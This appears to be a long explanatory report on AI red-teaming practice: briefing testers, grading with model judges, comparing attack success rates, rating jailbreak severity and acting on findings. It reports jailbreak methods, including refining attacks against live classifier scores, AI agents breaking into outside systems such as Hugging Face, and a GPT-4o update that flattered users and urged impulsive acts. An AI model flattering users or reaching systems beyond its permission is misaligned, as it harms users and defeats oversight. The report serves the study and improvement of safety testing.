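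The researchers also compared how much success rates varied with the risk area and with the model. On the log-odds scale, the baselines had a standard deviation of 0.214 across the three risk areas and 0.273 across the five target models. An increase of one standard deviation therefore multiplies the odds of success by about 1.24 for risk area and 1.31 for model. These increases would raise a success rate of 17%, which is close to the overall average, to about 20% and 21%. On these figures, a low success rate may reflect the chosen topic nearly as much as the model.

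### How far the results go

That comparison holds only for the five downloadable models. When the team added a commercial frontier model as a sixth target, the standard deviation between targets rose from 0.273 to 1.742. Switching models then typically changed the odds by a factor of about 5.7, far more than any change of topic did. The difference between a weak model and a strong one is much larger than the effect of the instructions, but developers and regulators usually have to judge one particular model, and for that the instructions still matter.

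The strongest result is the least certain to apply to frontier models. When the researchers analysed the commercial model alone, length had no significant effect (*p* = 0.328), and the effects of precision and examples were of borderline significance.

The findings on examples and definitions have a more basic weakness. The team assigned the risk area and its precision, as in a proper experiment, but examples and definitions came with the templates. Only the Anthropic and UK AISI templates had examples, and only the Meta and UK AISI templates had definitions. For each feature, the experiment therefore compared two templates with three others, however many attacks it ran. Even if the two templates with examples had beaten the other three, that result would occur by chance one time in ten, because there are ten ways to pick two templates from five.

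The templates also differed in ways that could easily explain the gap. Under Meta's template, attackers had to keep messages under 30 words and avoid blatant wording, and some of the resulting first drafts were harmless remarks about feeling low. Gray Swan's template was for professional hackers, and after the language model had rewritten it to cover self-harm, it still contained advice on what to do if a computer service failed to restart. These oddities may have lowered success rates more than any definition did.

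The researchers noticed this problem when they repeated the experiment with a frontier model as the attacker. When each template had its own baseline in the analysis, neither examples nor definitions had a significant effect (*p* = 0.083 and 0.182). Both became highly significant when the researchers removed those baselines, which overlap with the two properties. The data therefore don't show whether examples help or two particular templates just work better. Precision was significant in both analyses, so the evidence that it matters is stronger.

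Human testers might also respond to instructions differently from software. A bored crowd worker may skim a long page that a language model reads in full, and a virologist can recognize a dangerous answer without an example. The team used a single judge model, and another might have scored the answers differently. A count of successes also gives the same weight to a rude remark and a recipe for poison. A definition that stops testers from collecting trivial failures may therefore lower the success rate while improving the exercise.

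Rewriting instructions costs almost nothing compared with hiring more testers. A developer whose red team finds little could give a few testers a broader or reworded brief before deciding the model is sound. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* also argues that developers should publish their instructions, or at least describe them along the thirteen dimensions if the wording could help attackers. Unpublished instructions are one reason success rates from different exercises are so hard to compare.

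### Open-ended and assigned testing

Developers often want unexpected findings, so they have to give testers some freedom. They also want to know that somebody has checked every item on their list, which free exploration doesn't guarantee.

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) argue in *STAR* that testers without direction tend to look for familiar or easy weaknesses, especially if their pay rewards finding harms that are easy to spot, so hiring more testers may only produce more similar findings. At Google DeepMind, they instead generated a different assignment for each conversation. It named a rule for the model to break, how aggressive the tester should be, and a use case such as looking up information. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the assignment also named a demographic group. Testers had to choose their own topic before they began. In January 2024, 225 people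 held 8,360 conversations in this way.

The researchers then sorted samples from four sets of conversations into 20 themes. The sets came from their own STAR exercise, Anthropic's 2022 exercise, the 2023 DEF CON event, and real users who had flagged undesirable behaviour in a commercial system. The topics followed the instructions closely. About half of the STAR conversations fell under three themes about racism, gender and hatred of particular groups, which the researchers had deliberately targeted. In the Anthropic set, the most common theme was asking for help with malicious acts, which was much like one of the suggested topics. The DEF CON event included challenges about extracting secrets, and many of its conversations concerned passwords and private data.

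The real users mostly complained about other things. Two themes (advice and recommendations, and software and image analysis) together made up about 44% of the conversations they flagged, but less than 1.5% of each of the three red-teaming sets. Part of this difference is expected, because a user who flags bad advice may be annoyed rather than harmed. But bad advice can do harm, and hardly anyone in the three exercises looked for it.

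These figures weaken the case for both approaches. STAR's generated assignments may have covered the chosen area more evenly, although Weidinger and colleagues judged this from a map of the conversations. The assignments couldn't extend the search beyond the area the researchers had mapped. Anthropic's workers had far more freedom to choose topics but still missed what users complained about. Their goal of making an assistant misbehave ruled out most topics, since few people with that goal would think to ask it for ordinary advice.

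An easy remedy is for the developer to turn the most common user complaints into assignments for the next exercise. CSET suggests defining narrowly what a model may do instead of listing what it mustn't. Testers then try to get anything else out of it, and nobody has to predict every harm. This would suit a chatbot that books train tickets, but not a general assistant, which has to be able to discuss almost anything.

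Assigned tasks have a clearer advantage in testing for specialist dangers. Biologists who explore at will may each follow their own interests and never ask the same question. If they work through the same stages of a project, the developer can compare their judgements and see which stages nobody has tested. The wording of the assignment still matters. Among the starting questions that Ahmad and colleagues list, the one on violence and self-harm is whether the model refuses to support them, which can be answered yes or no. The one on natural science is where the model's abilities meaningfully change the risk, which a tester could spend weeks investigating.

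### Coaching testers

Testers who know nothing about a system spend much of their time learning what its developer could have told them. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company gave testers at the two government institutes the design of its safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed content policy, including specific forbidden requests and the criteria for judging answers. Testers could also see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they knew whether a change had made an attack more or less likely to trigger a block. During critical phases, the two sides were in touch every day.

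Anthropic wrote that this let the teams aim at the most valuable areas "rather than searching blindly for weaknesses". The testers found one universal jailbreak that led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards, because a patch would have stopped only that attack and left the underlying weakness. They also built software that improved a mediocre jailbreak step by step until it worked well, and live scores presumably make this easier. UK AISI agreed that its work had benefited from non-public tools and details of the safeguards.

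The claim that the briefing helped is plausible, because testers without one often can't tell which defence stopped them. But both partners have reasons to speak well of the partnership, and neither tested a second team without the briefing. Another argument for briefing testers is that determined attackers learn how a defence works over time, through trial and error or leaks, so a safeguard that works only while its design is secret is a poor one.

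The argument against coaching is that testers tend to look for the problems the developer describes. Someone with a list of ten known weaknesses will probably start by trying variations on them. Live classifier scores help testers defeat the classifiers but don't reveal failures the classifiers weren't built to catch, such as confident and wrong medical advice. Testers may also trust an outdated system diagram. But UK AISI's testers had OpenAI's internal guidance for ChatGPT agent and still found configuration errors in the agent.

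Much of the disagreement goes away if developers separate explaining how a system works from giving testers a list of harms or past findings. Explaining the system makes testers faster without steering them toward particular harms. A list does steer them, but a developer can hold it back for a while. The main drawback of explaining the system is that the exercise no longer shows how long an outsider would need to break it, so a developer that wants to know this has to keep some testers uninformed.

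### Running both in sequence

OpenAI's work on its image generator DALL·E 3 shows how open-ended testing can lead to assigned testing. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers exploring freely found gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI picked some of these areas and used GPT-4 to generate many more prompts from the testers' originals. OpenAI then checked automatically whether the language model that passes requests to DALL·E 3 had refused or sufficiently rewritten the prompts that broke the rules.

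Programmes can also run the two kinds of testing within one evaluation. NIST, the US standards agency, describes a joint test by the American and British institutes in which the model answered fixed sets of questions and attempted set tasks as an agent. A scientific expert studied it at work to understand its abilities in more detail, and machine-learning experts tried to jailbreak it.

Testers can't forget a briefing, so a sensible programme would begin with a small, varied group that has a broad goal and no list of known problems. The developer would sort the group's findings and add the areas that nobody had chosen to explore. Testers would then get a full briefing and work through assigned tasks in every area, some worded broadly and others naming a specific harm. Finally, they would have time to follow their own hunches, which would be more useful than on the first day because they would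 know the system well by then.

The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as adequate for testing most serious risks. In that time, a team could spend five days exploring, ten on assignments and five on its own leads. A team with one week would probably have to choose among these. If the developer already has good tests, the outside team should spend the week exploring, because the developer's staff can do the assignments themselves.

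### Agreeing on the scope before work starts

Computer-security firms settle most of these questions before an attack begins, in a separate stage called pre-engagement. The red team and its client, known as the host, agree on written rules of engagement that set out which systems the testers may attack, what kind of attacker they should imitate, which actions they must avoid, when they can publish, and what legal protection they have. The Gray Swan template comes from this tradition. Under it, professional hackers were asked to look for the most serious weaknesses first but record minor ones too. They could do nearly anything except destructive acts such as deleting data, and had to ask a named contact before doing anything likely to cause more harm than good.

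Published AI red-teaming exercises rarely describe a pre-engagement stage. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers about AI red-teaming and 69 about red-teaming computer systems. None of the AI papers reported such a stage, and none of the computer-security papers reported attacking an AI component.

A paper may not report every stage of an exercise. OpenAI and UK AISI must have agreed on some terms before the institute received unreleased safeguards, and many exercises with human testers include rules about conduct. But a record that both sides helped to write seems to be missing. Sinha and colleagues recommend that the host define the scope and the kinds of attacker, but that the red team contribute its experience before the rules are set.

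A written scope would show readers what the testers left out. If it excludes long conversations, images or every language but English, the results are not evidence about them. Dating the scope before testing starts would also make it harder for a developer to drop an awkward topic halfway through unnoticed. Describing a realistic attacker can change which tests are worth running. Sinha and colleagues criticise jailbreak research for ignoring easier ways to get the same material, such as a web search. They also think AI teams attack the model too often and the software around it too seldom, when a real intruder would attack whichever was weaker.

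Some specialists object that borrowing these habits would impose the wrong structure on a field that is changing fast. They have a point about scope, because a language model can fail in any conversation and people often disagree about whether it has. In a hacking test, by contrast, the client can list the computers the hacker may attack, and both sides will know whether the hacker got in. A strict scope could also rule out the exploration that leads to unexpected findings. But the two sides can set aside days for open-ended work in the rules, and they can amend the rules in writing when a tester finds something nobody planned for.

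Participants at the workshop behind CSET's recommendations acknowledged that AI red-teaming had no agreed best practices. Developers can keep better records before such practices exist. They already have the instructions, the briefing material and the list of risk areas, and could publish most of this in the system card, with a note of what they excluded and why. Developers and testers could also each state in advance what would count as a serious finding, so they don't have to start settling the question when a tester reports one.

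## How attempts become findings

A tester's report may describe a serious weakness, a trivial one, or something that sounds convincing but is nonsense, and the developer can't respond sensibly until someone works out which.

A good finding is reproducible and refers to a threat model, which identifies who could use the output and for what. Someone able to judge whether the output is correct and useful has checked it. The finding also has a severity rating and describes the attack in enough detail for an engineer to fix the cause. A report that the model "explained how to make a poison" meets none of these criteria. A better report would include the exact messages, the model version and settings, how many of 50 reruns gave the same result, a toxicologist's assessment of the answer's accuracy and usefulness, the kind of attacker the answer would help, and the safeguard that should have blocked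 it.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a reproduced finding raises the odds that a model can really produce a harmful output. If ε is the probability that a test would report such an output from a model that can't really produce one, the odds are multiplied by 1/ε. They rise twentyfold if ε is 5%, but only about threefold if it is 30%. Repeating a test lowers ε when the errors are random, but it doesn't help much if the grader mistakes confident but nonsensical answers for correct chemistry, because the grader will probably make the same mistake every time.

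### Documenting flaws at DEF CON 2024

The organisers of the second Generative Red Team event (GRT 2), at DEF CON in 2024, made careful reporting the main task. The previous year, participants had looked for single prompts that would make several companies' models fail, but at GRT 2 everyone tested one model with Inspect, free software from the UK institute, and reported its flaws to a team of judges (CSET 2024).

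There is no standard definition of a flaw in a language model, so the organisers defined one as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, a document describing how the model and its safeguards should behave. Agreeing with a bigoted statement or revealing personal data could count. This gave testers and judges a text to base their arguments on, but it also means that a developer can have fewer flaws by promising less in the model card. For example, bad medical advice isn't a flaw under this definition if the card doesn't mention medicine.

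Participants also had to show that their prompts were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, because a model may answer the same prompt differently each time. Suppose a model should give bad answers to a prompt at most 1% of the time, and a tester runs the prompt 50 times and gets four. If the true rate were 1%, she would get four or more in only about one such test in 600. That is strong evidence that the true rate is higher, unless she tried 600 prompts and reported the worst result, in which case luck could easily explain it. She should run the chosen prompt another 50 times and report the second set.

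The organisers stressed that testers need to run each prompt several times to see how often it makes the model fail. Software makes the repetition less tedious, but people had to decide which failures mattered, and the judges worked nonstop through the weekend to assess every report by hand. CSET, one of whose fellows won the challenge, called the event's rigour a step in the right direction. It also expected companies that automate their testing to still need experts, because people often disagree about what counts as a harm.

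### Who grades the output

The tester is usually the first to rate an attempt. She saw the whole conversation and knows what she was trying to get. But she may be paid for successes, and after hours of failed attempts even a vague answer can look like a success. She may also know too little about the subject to tell whether the answer is right.

A second rater has less at stake than the tester who made the attempt and can catch some of her rating mistakes, provided he doesn't see her rating first. Raters often disagree, as they did in Anthropic's 2022 crowd study. Frequent disagreement may mean that nobody has defined success clearly, which the developer should fix before collecting more ratings. But agreement doesn't prove that the raters are right, since two people without chemistry training can both be impressed by a recipe that wouldn't work.

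An expert can check an answer's substance by recalculating quantities, noticing missing steps, and saying whether a textbook already contains the whole answer. But experts are scarce and slow, and they usually judge from the text alone because nobody is going to test a weapon recipe in a laboratory. They may also overrate an answer's value to a novice because they fill in gaps without noticing. Asking them to list what a reader would still need to know should reduce this error.

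For thousands of attempts, developers mostly use another language model as the judge. It can make two kinds of mistake. It can miss a harmful answer, or it can count a harmless one as harmful, such as a refusal in unusual words or a convincing but wrong set of instructions. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these errors distort an attack success rate. If α is the true success rate, the judge will on average report

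reported rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

When real successes are rare, false alarms can make up most of the successes a judge reports. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attempts really succeed, and the judge catches 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failures. It will flag 90 real successes and 495 false ones, giving a success rate of about 5.9% when the true rate is 1%. An expert who reads only the 585 flagged answers can remove the false alarms. Finding the ten missed successes is much harder, because they are scattered among 9,415 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 500 of those would contain one about half the time at best.

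Chouldechova and colleagues also give an example of two models that each have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, yet its average estimate is 60% for one and 46% for the other. These numbers imply that the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 30% of failures on the first model, against 76% and 16% on the second. Reporting only the judge's overall accuracy would hide this difference in errors.

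Two judges often marked Claude 2.1's distinctive style of safe answer as harmful, though they rarely made this mistake with other models. Another judge counted replies containing only the special codes for an unknown word or the end of a text as successful attacks, until the researchers filtered them out. Attacks that confuse the target with gibberish may also make it invent an answer, which a judge can mistake for real help. Such an attack may therefore get a higher success rate than a plain one partly because it produces more nonsense.

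AI graders can also miss a case because they weren't given the right material to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for tests in which its models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts and announced three incidents in July. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found that the AI agent searching for relevant transcripts had missed some, and that the missed transcripts contained a fourth incident. The company then screened about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Making the first screen broad is sensible because a more careful review can discard false alarms but can't recover transcripts the screen missed.

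These graders work best together. The model judge can sort all the attempts, a second person can check a sample from each group, and an expert can read everything that might be serious. The developer should measure the judge's errors separately for each model and each kind of attack, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend.

### Why success rates can't simply be compared

Even a perfect judge would not make success rates from different exercises comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, write that rates can be meaningfully compared only if they estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare and measure those quantities accurately. They give the analogy of a drug trial that compares survival after two years on a new treatment with survival after three years on the old one. The new drug would probably look better, and adding patients would not fix the comparison.

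Testers often break the first condition by counting tries differently. One study reported that its attack succeeded on 89% of requests, against 31% for a rival method on the same model. But it collected 392 answers to each request and submitted the one that looked most harmful, while the rival got only one answer per request. If each answer has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

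Giving testers more tries at each task can raise the success rate they report. In a hypothetical test of 100 forbidden tasks, 20 succeed on 30% of tries, 40 succeed on 5%, and 40 never succeed. With one try per task, testers should expect 6 successes from the first group and 2 from the second, a rate of 8%. With ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, for each task in the first group, and 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, for each in the second. If one success in ten tries is enough to count a task, testers should expect about 35 successes. Two developers could therefore correctly report 8% and 35% for the same model.

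A reader can't convert a success rate for one try per task into a rate for several tries, or the reverse. If 8 of 100 tasks always succeeded and the other 92 never did, the rate would be 8% with either one try or ten. If all 100 tasks succeeded 8% of the time, ten tries would raise the rate to 57%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they made a model's word choices more random. The success rate for single answers stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate for the best of 49 answers rose because many tasks that had almost never succeeded now succeeded occasionally.

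Plain repetition can rival a clever attack. Researchers asked Llama 2, an older Meta model, each of 160 supposedly harmful questions 50 times without disguising them, and 83% of the questions got at least one answer that the judge counted as a success. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods scored 88% with a similar number of tries. The two studies used different judges, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the researchers reasonably ask inventors of new attacks to show that their attacks beat repetition.

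Some of those 160 questions were also barely harmful, such as requests for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten on political activities, the researchers thought that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such questions may only mean that the model was being useful.

In a contest that Gray Swan (2025) ran with UK AISI, entrants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (3.4%) succeeded. That is an average of 64 successes for each combination of the 22 models and 44 harmful behaviours. Although the success rate per attempt was low, the rate per goal would probably have been very high.

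Even a single publisher may use several measures. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards against chemical misuse break within one attempt at 1.4%. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon a rate of 2.3% within 15 attacks that plant hidden instructions in material an agent reads. The second rate allows 15 times as many attempts. If each attempt were independent, a 1.4% chance per attempt would become 19% after 15. The two tests also measure different dangers, so the figures don't show which model is safer.

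Kaur adds that a success rate depends on the attack procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers draw their samples, as well as on the model, so it can change even when the model stays the same. Testers may also learn little about the model from a high rate. If an attack works 90% of the time on both safe and unsafe models, its success doesn't help them tell which kind they are testing.

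Models can be compared when one group runs the same tests on all of them. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, developers had usually compared a new model's safeguards with those of their own previous model. In July 2026 the non-profit FAR.AI instead combined more than 60 publicly documented techniques into 1,500 attacks on each of four models. It counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on over three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The ranking is believable because the attacks and the threshold were the same for all four, but it applies only to known techniques, and FAR.AI calls its standard a floor.

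FAR.AI also estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Cost can be more informative than a success rate, because cheap failures matter little to an attacker. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* divides the cost of all runs by the number that succeeded. On one hacking challenge, a leading model succeeded in only 1.7% of runs, but each run cost $3.81, so a success cost about $224 on average, which most criminals could afford.

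Developers don't always need a rate. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable as an existence proof, where one confirmed example shows that a failure is possible. The developer then needs to know how bad that failure is.

### Rating severity

In July 2026, after a dispute over how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 had been, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It developed the draft with partners in Glasswing, its software-security project. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (none, or "informational") through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

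| Axis | What it measures | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools | Nothing new | Expert-level output, or much faster work for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or attack types the technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many different kinds |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort and skill with language models an attack takes once someone knows the technique | Much human work | The model does most of it |
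| Discoverability | How easily attackers could obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeping it secret | Already public |

The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Otherwise the assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can then use judgement to raise but not lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output that is dangerous on its own, a weakness that will take a long time to fix, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with other known ones. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes two of Anthropic's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, and getting a standard tutorial example of a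 database attack is CJS-0.

Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show why the date matters. Log4Shell was a severe flaw in Log4j, a logging tool used by a huge number of Java programs, and it became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been large, and the assessor would have gone on to score the other axes. A technique that worked only on this flaw would have scored zero for breadth, but the assessor could still have raised the final level because the flaw was new, critical and in widely used software. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would give attackers no capability gain, scoring would stop, and the result would be CJS-0.

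This is a good way to measure the extra harm that a jailbreak makes possible, and it prevents alarm over material that anyone can find. But a jailbreak of a better-defended model may score zero if a rival's poorly defended model gives the same help. FAR.AI's results suggest that an attacker could just use the rival's model, so fixing one model might achieve little by itself. If every developer reasoned this way, though, none would have much reason to fix its model first.

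The choice of baseline is also where a developer's interests matter most. The baseline depends on which tools attackers are assumed to have and how well those tools perform, and a company whose model has just failed would prefer a high estimate, which makes the jailbreak's added capability look smaller. The rule against lowering a score doesn't prevent this, because a lenient first score can stop the process before the rule applies. CNAS (2026), a think tank, wrote in June that the exact severity of the Fable 5 jailbreak was still in dispute, and Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* accused the company of trying to set rules for the whole industry. Anthropic did invite criticism of the draft, and developers know more than anyone about how jailbreaks work. An outside assessor could score the capability gain, or the developer could publish the tools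 it used as a baseline so others could repeat the comparison.

A smaller problem with adding the scores is that a weak jailbreak can gain points on two axes for being public and easy to use, while a powerful one loses points if a trusted reporter keeps it secret. The rating reflects the immediate risk, but it could become outdated as soon as the jailbreak leaks.

The industry has since produced a similar proposal, the Jailbreak Rating Framework, which the Frontier Model Forum released in November 2026 (Tom's Hardware, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum. The framework's four components are very similar to the earlier ones, and each is scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain sets both a minimum and a maximum for the final rating, and a zero means that the developer should still handle the problem through its ordinary policies.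 The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Broader authorship should make the framework easier for governments to accept, although the Forum's members are still the companies whose models it will be used to rate.

A rating can also leave out the baseline. 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security team, scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 40% of the weight to the share of companies and models affected, 30% to how easily the technique transfers between subjects, and 30% to how dangerous the outputs are. None of these terms measures what attackers could already do, so a Log4Shell jailbreak today wouldn't lose points just because scanners had caught up. Leaving out the baseline makes scores more stable and easier to check, but less useful for deciding what to fix first.

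### Turning findings into automated tests

Once a developer has confirmed and rated a finding, it will want to know whether the next model has the same weakness. Someone has to reduce the finding to the messages that made the attack work and define what counts as success. Software can then run the attack, usually with many variations, on every new version of the model.

Several organisations now routinely turn attacks into reusable tests. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announced a free scanner with 179 automated attacks covering 35 families of weakness, plus six attacks from its bug bounty. Paying customers get nearly 500 more that 0DIN hasn't yet published. Gray Swan draws the attacks for its tracker from public contests but keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in models' training data. Secrecy keeps a test useful for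 longer but makes it harder for outsiders to check.

The main loss in replaying a recorded attack is the tester's ability to react, since the attack continues with the next line even if it no longer fits. The problem is worse with agents, which act through a series of tool calls such as opening a file or sending an email. One benchmark, b3, condenses human attacks from an online game into snapshots and grades only the agent's next tool call. Snyk's *How We Evaluate Model Risk* objects that this misses harmful calls that come three steps later or reach the same result with a different tool. Snyk sells security products and was promoting its own method, but the objection is sound.

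Automation can also make the evidence look larger than it is. If a language model writes 100 variations on each of ten human attacks, the developer has 1,000 tests but perhaps only ten separate ideas. One patch may block all 100 variations of an attack. Kaur's calculations assume that trials are roughly independent, so entering all 1,000 tests would produce far too much confidence in the results.

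Automated tests also become outdated, because a model trained on old attacks will probably pass them. The data company Scale AI once ranked models using 1,000 human-written prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, but its *Adversarial Robustness* marks that ranking as retired from January 2025.

Some findings never become tests because software can't grade them. A program can check whether an agent sent off a private file, but it would struggle to reproduce the Deloitte panel's observation that Mythos 5 often noticed a scientific flaw in a request and carried on regardless. A developer that keeps only its automated tests will gradually come to test for the harms that are easiest to score. Keeping the original conversation and the tester's explanation with each test takes very little effort, and it lets a person resume the attack on the next model when the recorded version stops working.

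## What happens to a finding inside and outside the company

A red team can find a serious weakness, document it well and still change nothing, because testers rarely decide what happens next. Somebody else has to accept the finding, assign an engineer to fix it and, if the fix will take time, delay the release.

### From a report to a release decision

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes this route for GPT-6 Astra, the first model the company rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, one level above "High". OpenAI tracked outside testers' findings and the progress of fixes throughout testing. Staff then wrote an internal report on the safeguards, and OpenAI published a summary without the details that might help attackers. The company's Safety Advisory Group used the internal report to make a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decided the safeguards were good enough for a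 public launch.

In OpenAI's description, testers took no part in either of these last two steps. One reason to leave them out is that someone who has spent weeks on one weakness may overrate it. But the people deciding may then know a finding only from a summary that the tester never sees. Letting testers read the passage about their work and attach a short objection if they disagree would take almost no effort.

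OpenAI's leaders can delay a release. In the weeks before Astra's September launch, they delayed parts of the model's development and release while the company strengthened the safeguards. The company had already paused some training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it restarted one large training run only on 28 August. OpenAI attributed these delays to Astra's hacking ability and to the break-in, so they don't show that a red team's report could have stopped the launch by itself.

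### Retesting GPT-6 Astra

After engineers fix a weakness, someone has to check that the fix works and that later training hasn't undone it. When OpenAI retested Astra against old jailbreaks, it also tried systematic variations on them, which matters because a fix may block only the original wording. In much of its internal red-teaming, including the search for new methods, OpenAI used the model's private reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies, which ordinary attackers can't see.

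OpenAI reported no material regressions on the old jailbreaks. For those aimed at cyberattacks, it checked whether the jailbroken model could complete a task in ExploitBench, a benchmark in which models try to turn known software flaws into working attacks. The model did not complete any with either the old jailbreaks or the variations. However, the search for new methods found jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks. OpenAI added defences against these jailbreaks and was still testing them when it published the system card.

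Under this test, a jailbreak that got Astra to explain half of an attack would not count as a failure. The test suits OpenAI's main concern, severe harm from working attacks, but passing it doesn't mean that Astra refused every old jailbreak.

Four private red-teaming firms also attacked the safeguards, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. They could see which layer of the defences had blocked an attempt, so they got feedback on each attack almost at once. OpenAI asked them for full records of their attacks so that its staff could reproduce them. The company said its longstanding relationships with such firms let testers learn its policies and refine their methods over several launches. Returning testers may also recognise an old weakness in a new form, but they have a reason to stay on good terms with a regular customer.

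### Red teams with little influence

Some managers don't want testers to replay old attacks. One told a tester to use his imagination, since the engineers would already have fixed anything documented online. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports this from interviews with 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. They included company staff, contractors, university researchers and a product manager, and more than half had under a year's experience.

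Their red teams mostly came in late. Eleven interviewees described testing that began after colleagues had built the software, and four described testing just before public release. By then, fixing a flaw in the basic design means expensive rework and a missed launch date. The red teams were also usually smaller than the blue teams, which defend the system. On one government project, six junior red-teamers faced 17 senior engineers. On another, the entire red team was four part-time interns.

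Some interviewees described open pressure to find less. On the fifth day of one test, a boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team win to avoid trouble later. Another team, testing weather-prediction software, paused the sensors linked to the AI system and generated reports of invented disasters. Managers at first thought the fake reports might make good social media promotion. When they understood the implications, they were furious and ordered the team to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which lay in the system's architecture.

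Other red teams had too narrow a job to find much. At a social media company, four testers divided up a list of banned keywords and discussed nothing else. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant firm on AI safety, because regulators would go after the least compliant and the safest would annoy its customers. One researcher thought that working closely with developers could also narrow the search, because red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model tended to attack it where those colleagues expected.

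Ren and colleagues found their interviewees through social networks and referrals, so the sample may overrepresent people with a grievance. The keyword lists also reflect Chinese regulation. The study therefore can't show how common these problems are, or whether they occur at Anthropic or OpenAI. But late testing and costly rework would create the same temptation anywhere. Ren and colleagues recommend involving red teams from the start of development, when a design is still easy to change. It would also help if red teams didn't report to the manager responsible for the launch, since staff at one company joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides.

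### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A warning can also have no effect even when nobody tries to suppress it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI describes how the update got through its review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

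OpenAI's review included automated tests, safety checks and a trial with a small number of users. Experienced staff also talked to the model in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". OpenAI lists these separately from red-teaming, which it reserves for frontier models and risky new products. Some testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, though its staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

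The automated tests generally looked good and the trial users seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

User ratings probably misled OpenAI twice, first in training and then in testing. The update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Its trials with users also rely on measures such as these ratings, so if people like being agreed with, a model trained to please them will do well in the trials. Since the automated tests didn't cover sycophancy, the testers'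 unease was the best warning OpenAI had.

OpenAI admitted that releasing the update was "the wrong call" and said it would formally treat problems with deception, hallucination, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and trial results were good. Each launch would need explicit approval of the model's behaviour. OpenAI also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some updates early, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

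OpenAI's decision was more defensible than it may look in hindsight. Experienced testers may feel that something is slightly off about many updates that turn out fine, and OpenAI didn't say how often this happens. The remark also came without the example, severity rating or failure count that findings usually include. But the company could have delayed the update for a few days and asked the testers to work out what was bothering them. Two days of public use were enough to reveal the problem. The new rule lets impressions block a launch, but OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object or who could overrule them.

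### Reporting a problem from outside

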